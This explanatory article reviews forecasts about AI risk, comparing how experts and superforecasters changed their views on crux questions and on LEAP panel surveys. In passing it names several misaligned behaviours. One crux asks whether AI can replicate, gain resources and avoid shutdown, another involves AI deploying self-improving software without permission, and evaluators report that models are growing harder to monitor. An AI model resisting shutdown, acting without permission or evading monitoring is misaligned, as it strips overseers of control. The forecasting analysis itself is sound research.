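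| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Open | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | Needs a new survey | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Open | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The answer counts as yes if people found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. A yes now seems to lack only a formal ruling by the study's panel of experts.

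The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group expected it to change their estimates of the risk much. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was slightly lower if it happened. The mathematical result therefore leaves the gap between them about as wide as it was.

The coding question is harder to judge. AI agents now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict conditions. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to a benchmark run by the testing organization METR. Models have improved since, but a strict judge could still say no. The answer hardly matters for the gap, because a yes would leave the skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned at 25%. A no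 would have changed the concerned group's forecast more, lowering their median to 16%.

The forecasting question compares an AI system with the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. An AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark in July 2026, so a yes now looks likely. *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier Institute update on that benchmark, reports that Nate Silver expected AI to match superforecasters in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two, which was much closer. A reader of the update thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of many people, but the forecasting question makes almost exactly that comparison.

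The skeptics gave the mathematics and coding results higher probabilities than the concerned group did, while the concerned group gave the forecasting result a higher one (33% against 19%). If all three questions count as met, the ratios of these probabilities nearly cancel, leaving the skeptics ahead by less than one deciban. So recent AI progress has not proved either side of the 2023 study to be the better forecaster.

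Other questions resemble recent news but describe something quite different. To meet the "AI writes AI" crux, for example, an AI must write software that is better at writing AI software, without being asked, and then deploy it without permission. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it does so at people's request. Nearly all the study's participants agreed that an AI doing this unasked would be a bad sign, but they might disagree about what it means when people request the work. When METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey about AI speeding up AI research, it noted that people still disagreed significantly about how to interpret measurements of this ability.

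### The cruxes that could still matter

The best convergent crux is whether testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that question is still open. To count, the evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely simulate it. If testing projects disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

Evaluators have reported that models can do more on their own and are becoming harder to monitor. These findings are relevant to the question but not enough to resolve it as a yes, and no evaluator seems to have publicly concluded that a model has all three abilities. If the deadline of December 31, 2030 passes without a yes, the concerned group's median would fall only slightly, from 25% to 22.8%.

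The question about superforecasters can't resolve until someone surveys the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030. Their median would have to rise from 0.38% to at least 5%, or more than 11 decibans. A consistent forecaster at 0.38% can give at most a 7.6% chance that their estimate will ever reach 5%. The skeptics gave the median a 5% chance of reaching 5% by 2030, which is close to that limit, and the concerned group gave it 30%, which is well above it. If the concerned group is right, the superforecasters' current estimates are too low by their own standards.

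The five alignment researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares, who has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, probably won't halve his estimate. The wording sets no starting numbers for the others, which may make it hard to check whether they have halved theirs. For example, Nanda recently gave a figure of at least 10%, but we can't tell whether that is a halving without knowing what he would have said in 2023.

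None of this proves that the participants' views have stayed the same, since people are poor at predicting what will change their minds. Finding out whether their views have changed would require asking them again.

### The same forecasters, nine months later

The Institute now does this regularly with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), though mostly on other questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and researchers at policy think tanks, a much broader group than the concerned participants of 2023.

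*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. It also attributes only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel has underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that forecast implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. The 2022 superforecasters gave a similar average probability, 9.7%, to the AI results that surprised them.

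In Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026), the Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 on this scale is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by more than half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The public's answers barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, which left the public further from the experts than before.

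This is better evidence of convergence than either debate produced. The same people answered both times, so dropouts can't explain it, and the superforecasters moved toward the experts even as the experts moved up. Their most common choice for AI's most likely level changed from the technology of a decade to the technology of a century. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The survey can't show what caused the changes, though nine months of rapid AI progress is the obvious candidate.

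Adding up the average probabilities that each group gave to the higher levels shows how close they now are:

| AI's impact by 2040 is at least | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Gap in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 (electricity) | 70% | 65.5% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Level 9 (agriculture) | 35% | 31.5% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Level 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% | 2.5 | 1.2 |

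In percentage points, the gap in the last row is close to the 2022 gap on extinction from AI, which was 2.6 points. In log-odds, the 2022 gap was 9.1 decibans, more than seven times the gap in the last row. Measured in log-odds, the panel's experts and superforecasters have almost no disagreement left about how important AI will be.

On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also gave an earlier median date than the experts (2028 versus 2030) for the first model to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human eight hours.

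The AGI question is a little awkward because it is about what the panelists will say rather than what AI will be able to do. Readers of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already found an error in how the first report presented a question of this type, and the Institute corrected it.

Even these forecasts may be too slow. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model could do with 80% success took a human 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

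Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues describe two large surveys of AI researchers, a year apart, in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. They add that framing such a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the exact dates are not very reliable.

### What this says about catastrophe

Forecasters can agree that AI will be important and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. Level 10 puts AI on a par with the rise of humans, the comparison that most worries the concerned group, but a forecaster can choose it and expect a wonderful result. In Wave 8, 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

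The 2023 study also gives reason to doubt that agreement about AI's capabilities is enough to narrow the gap, since its two groups agreed that AI would very probably outperform humans at most thinking by 2100 and still disagreed enormously about the risk.

The Institute's post on Wave 8 doesn't include a question about catastrophe, but the panel's experts answered one in May and June 2026. Their median forecast was a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance to an event with the same death toll and deadline, and superforecasters gave it 2.13%.

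Between the new experts' 5% and the old superforecasters' 2.13%, the gap is about 3 percentage points, down from about 10, or just under 4 decibans, down from 8. But these are different experts. Many of those in the tournament came from a community where worry about AI is common, while the LEAP panel draws on a wider range of fields. Replacing worried experts with less worried ones would narrow the gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

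To know whether the gap has narrowed, we would need to ask the 2022 participants the extinction question again, and no published survey seems to have done so. A repeat survey would be worthwhile because it would be cheap and the superforecasters have had more reason than most to reconsider. A higher median now would suggest that their low estimates depended partly on expecting slow progress. If they still gave a median near 0.38% after four years of being surprised by AI, their doubts about extinction must rest on other reasons, such as how hard it is to kill everyone.

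### Closer estimates on biological risk

The Institute has also asked experts and skilled forecasters how much AI adds to the risk from biological threats. The two groups disagreed less about this than about extinction, possibly because the questions have nearer deadlines and outcomes that can be scored, so the evidence constrains their estimates more.

The tournament's results only partly support this explanation. Its four surprising AI questions had near deadlines and clear outcomes, yet the experts and superforecasters were still 4 to 6 decibans apart on them, which is closer than the 9.1 decibans on extinction but still far from agreement. They were only 3.2 decibans apart on a catastrophic natural pandemic by 2100, despite the distant deadline.

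With natural pandemics, both groups could start from the same historical record, which may matter more than a near deadline. Forecasters can use part of that record for questions about AI and biology, because they know how often epidemics happen and how many people they kill, and only have to judge how much AI changes those figures. The two groups have no such figures for human extinction caused by AI.
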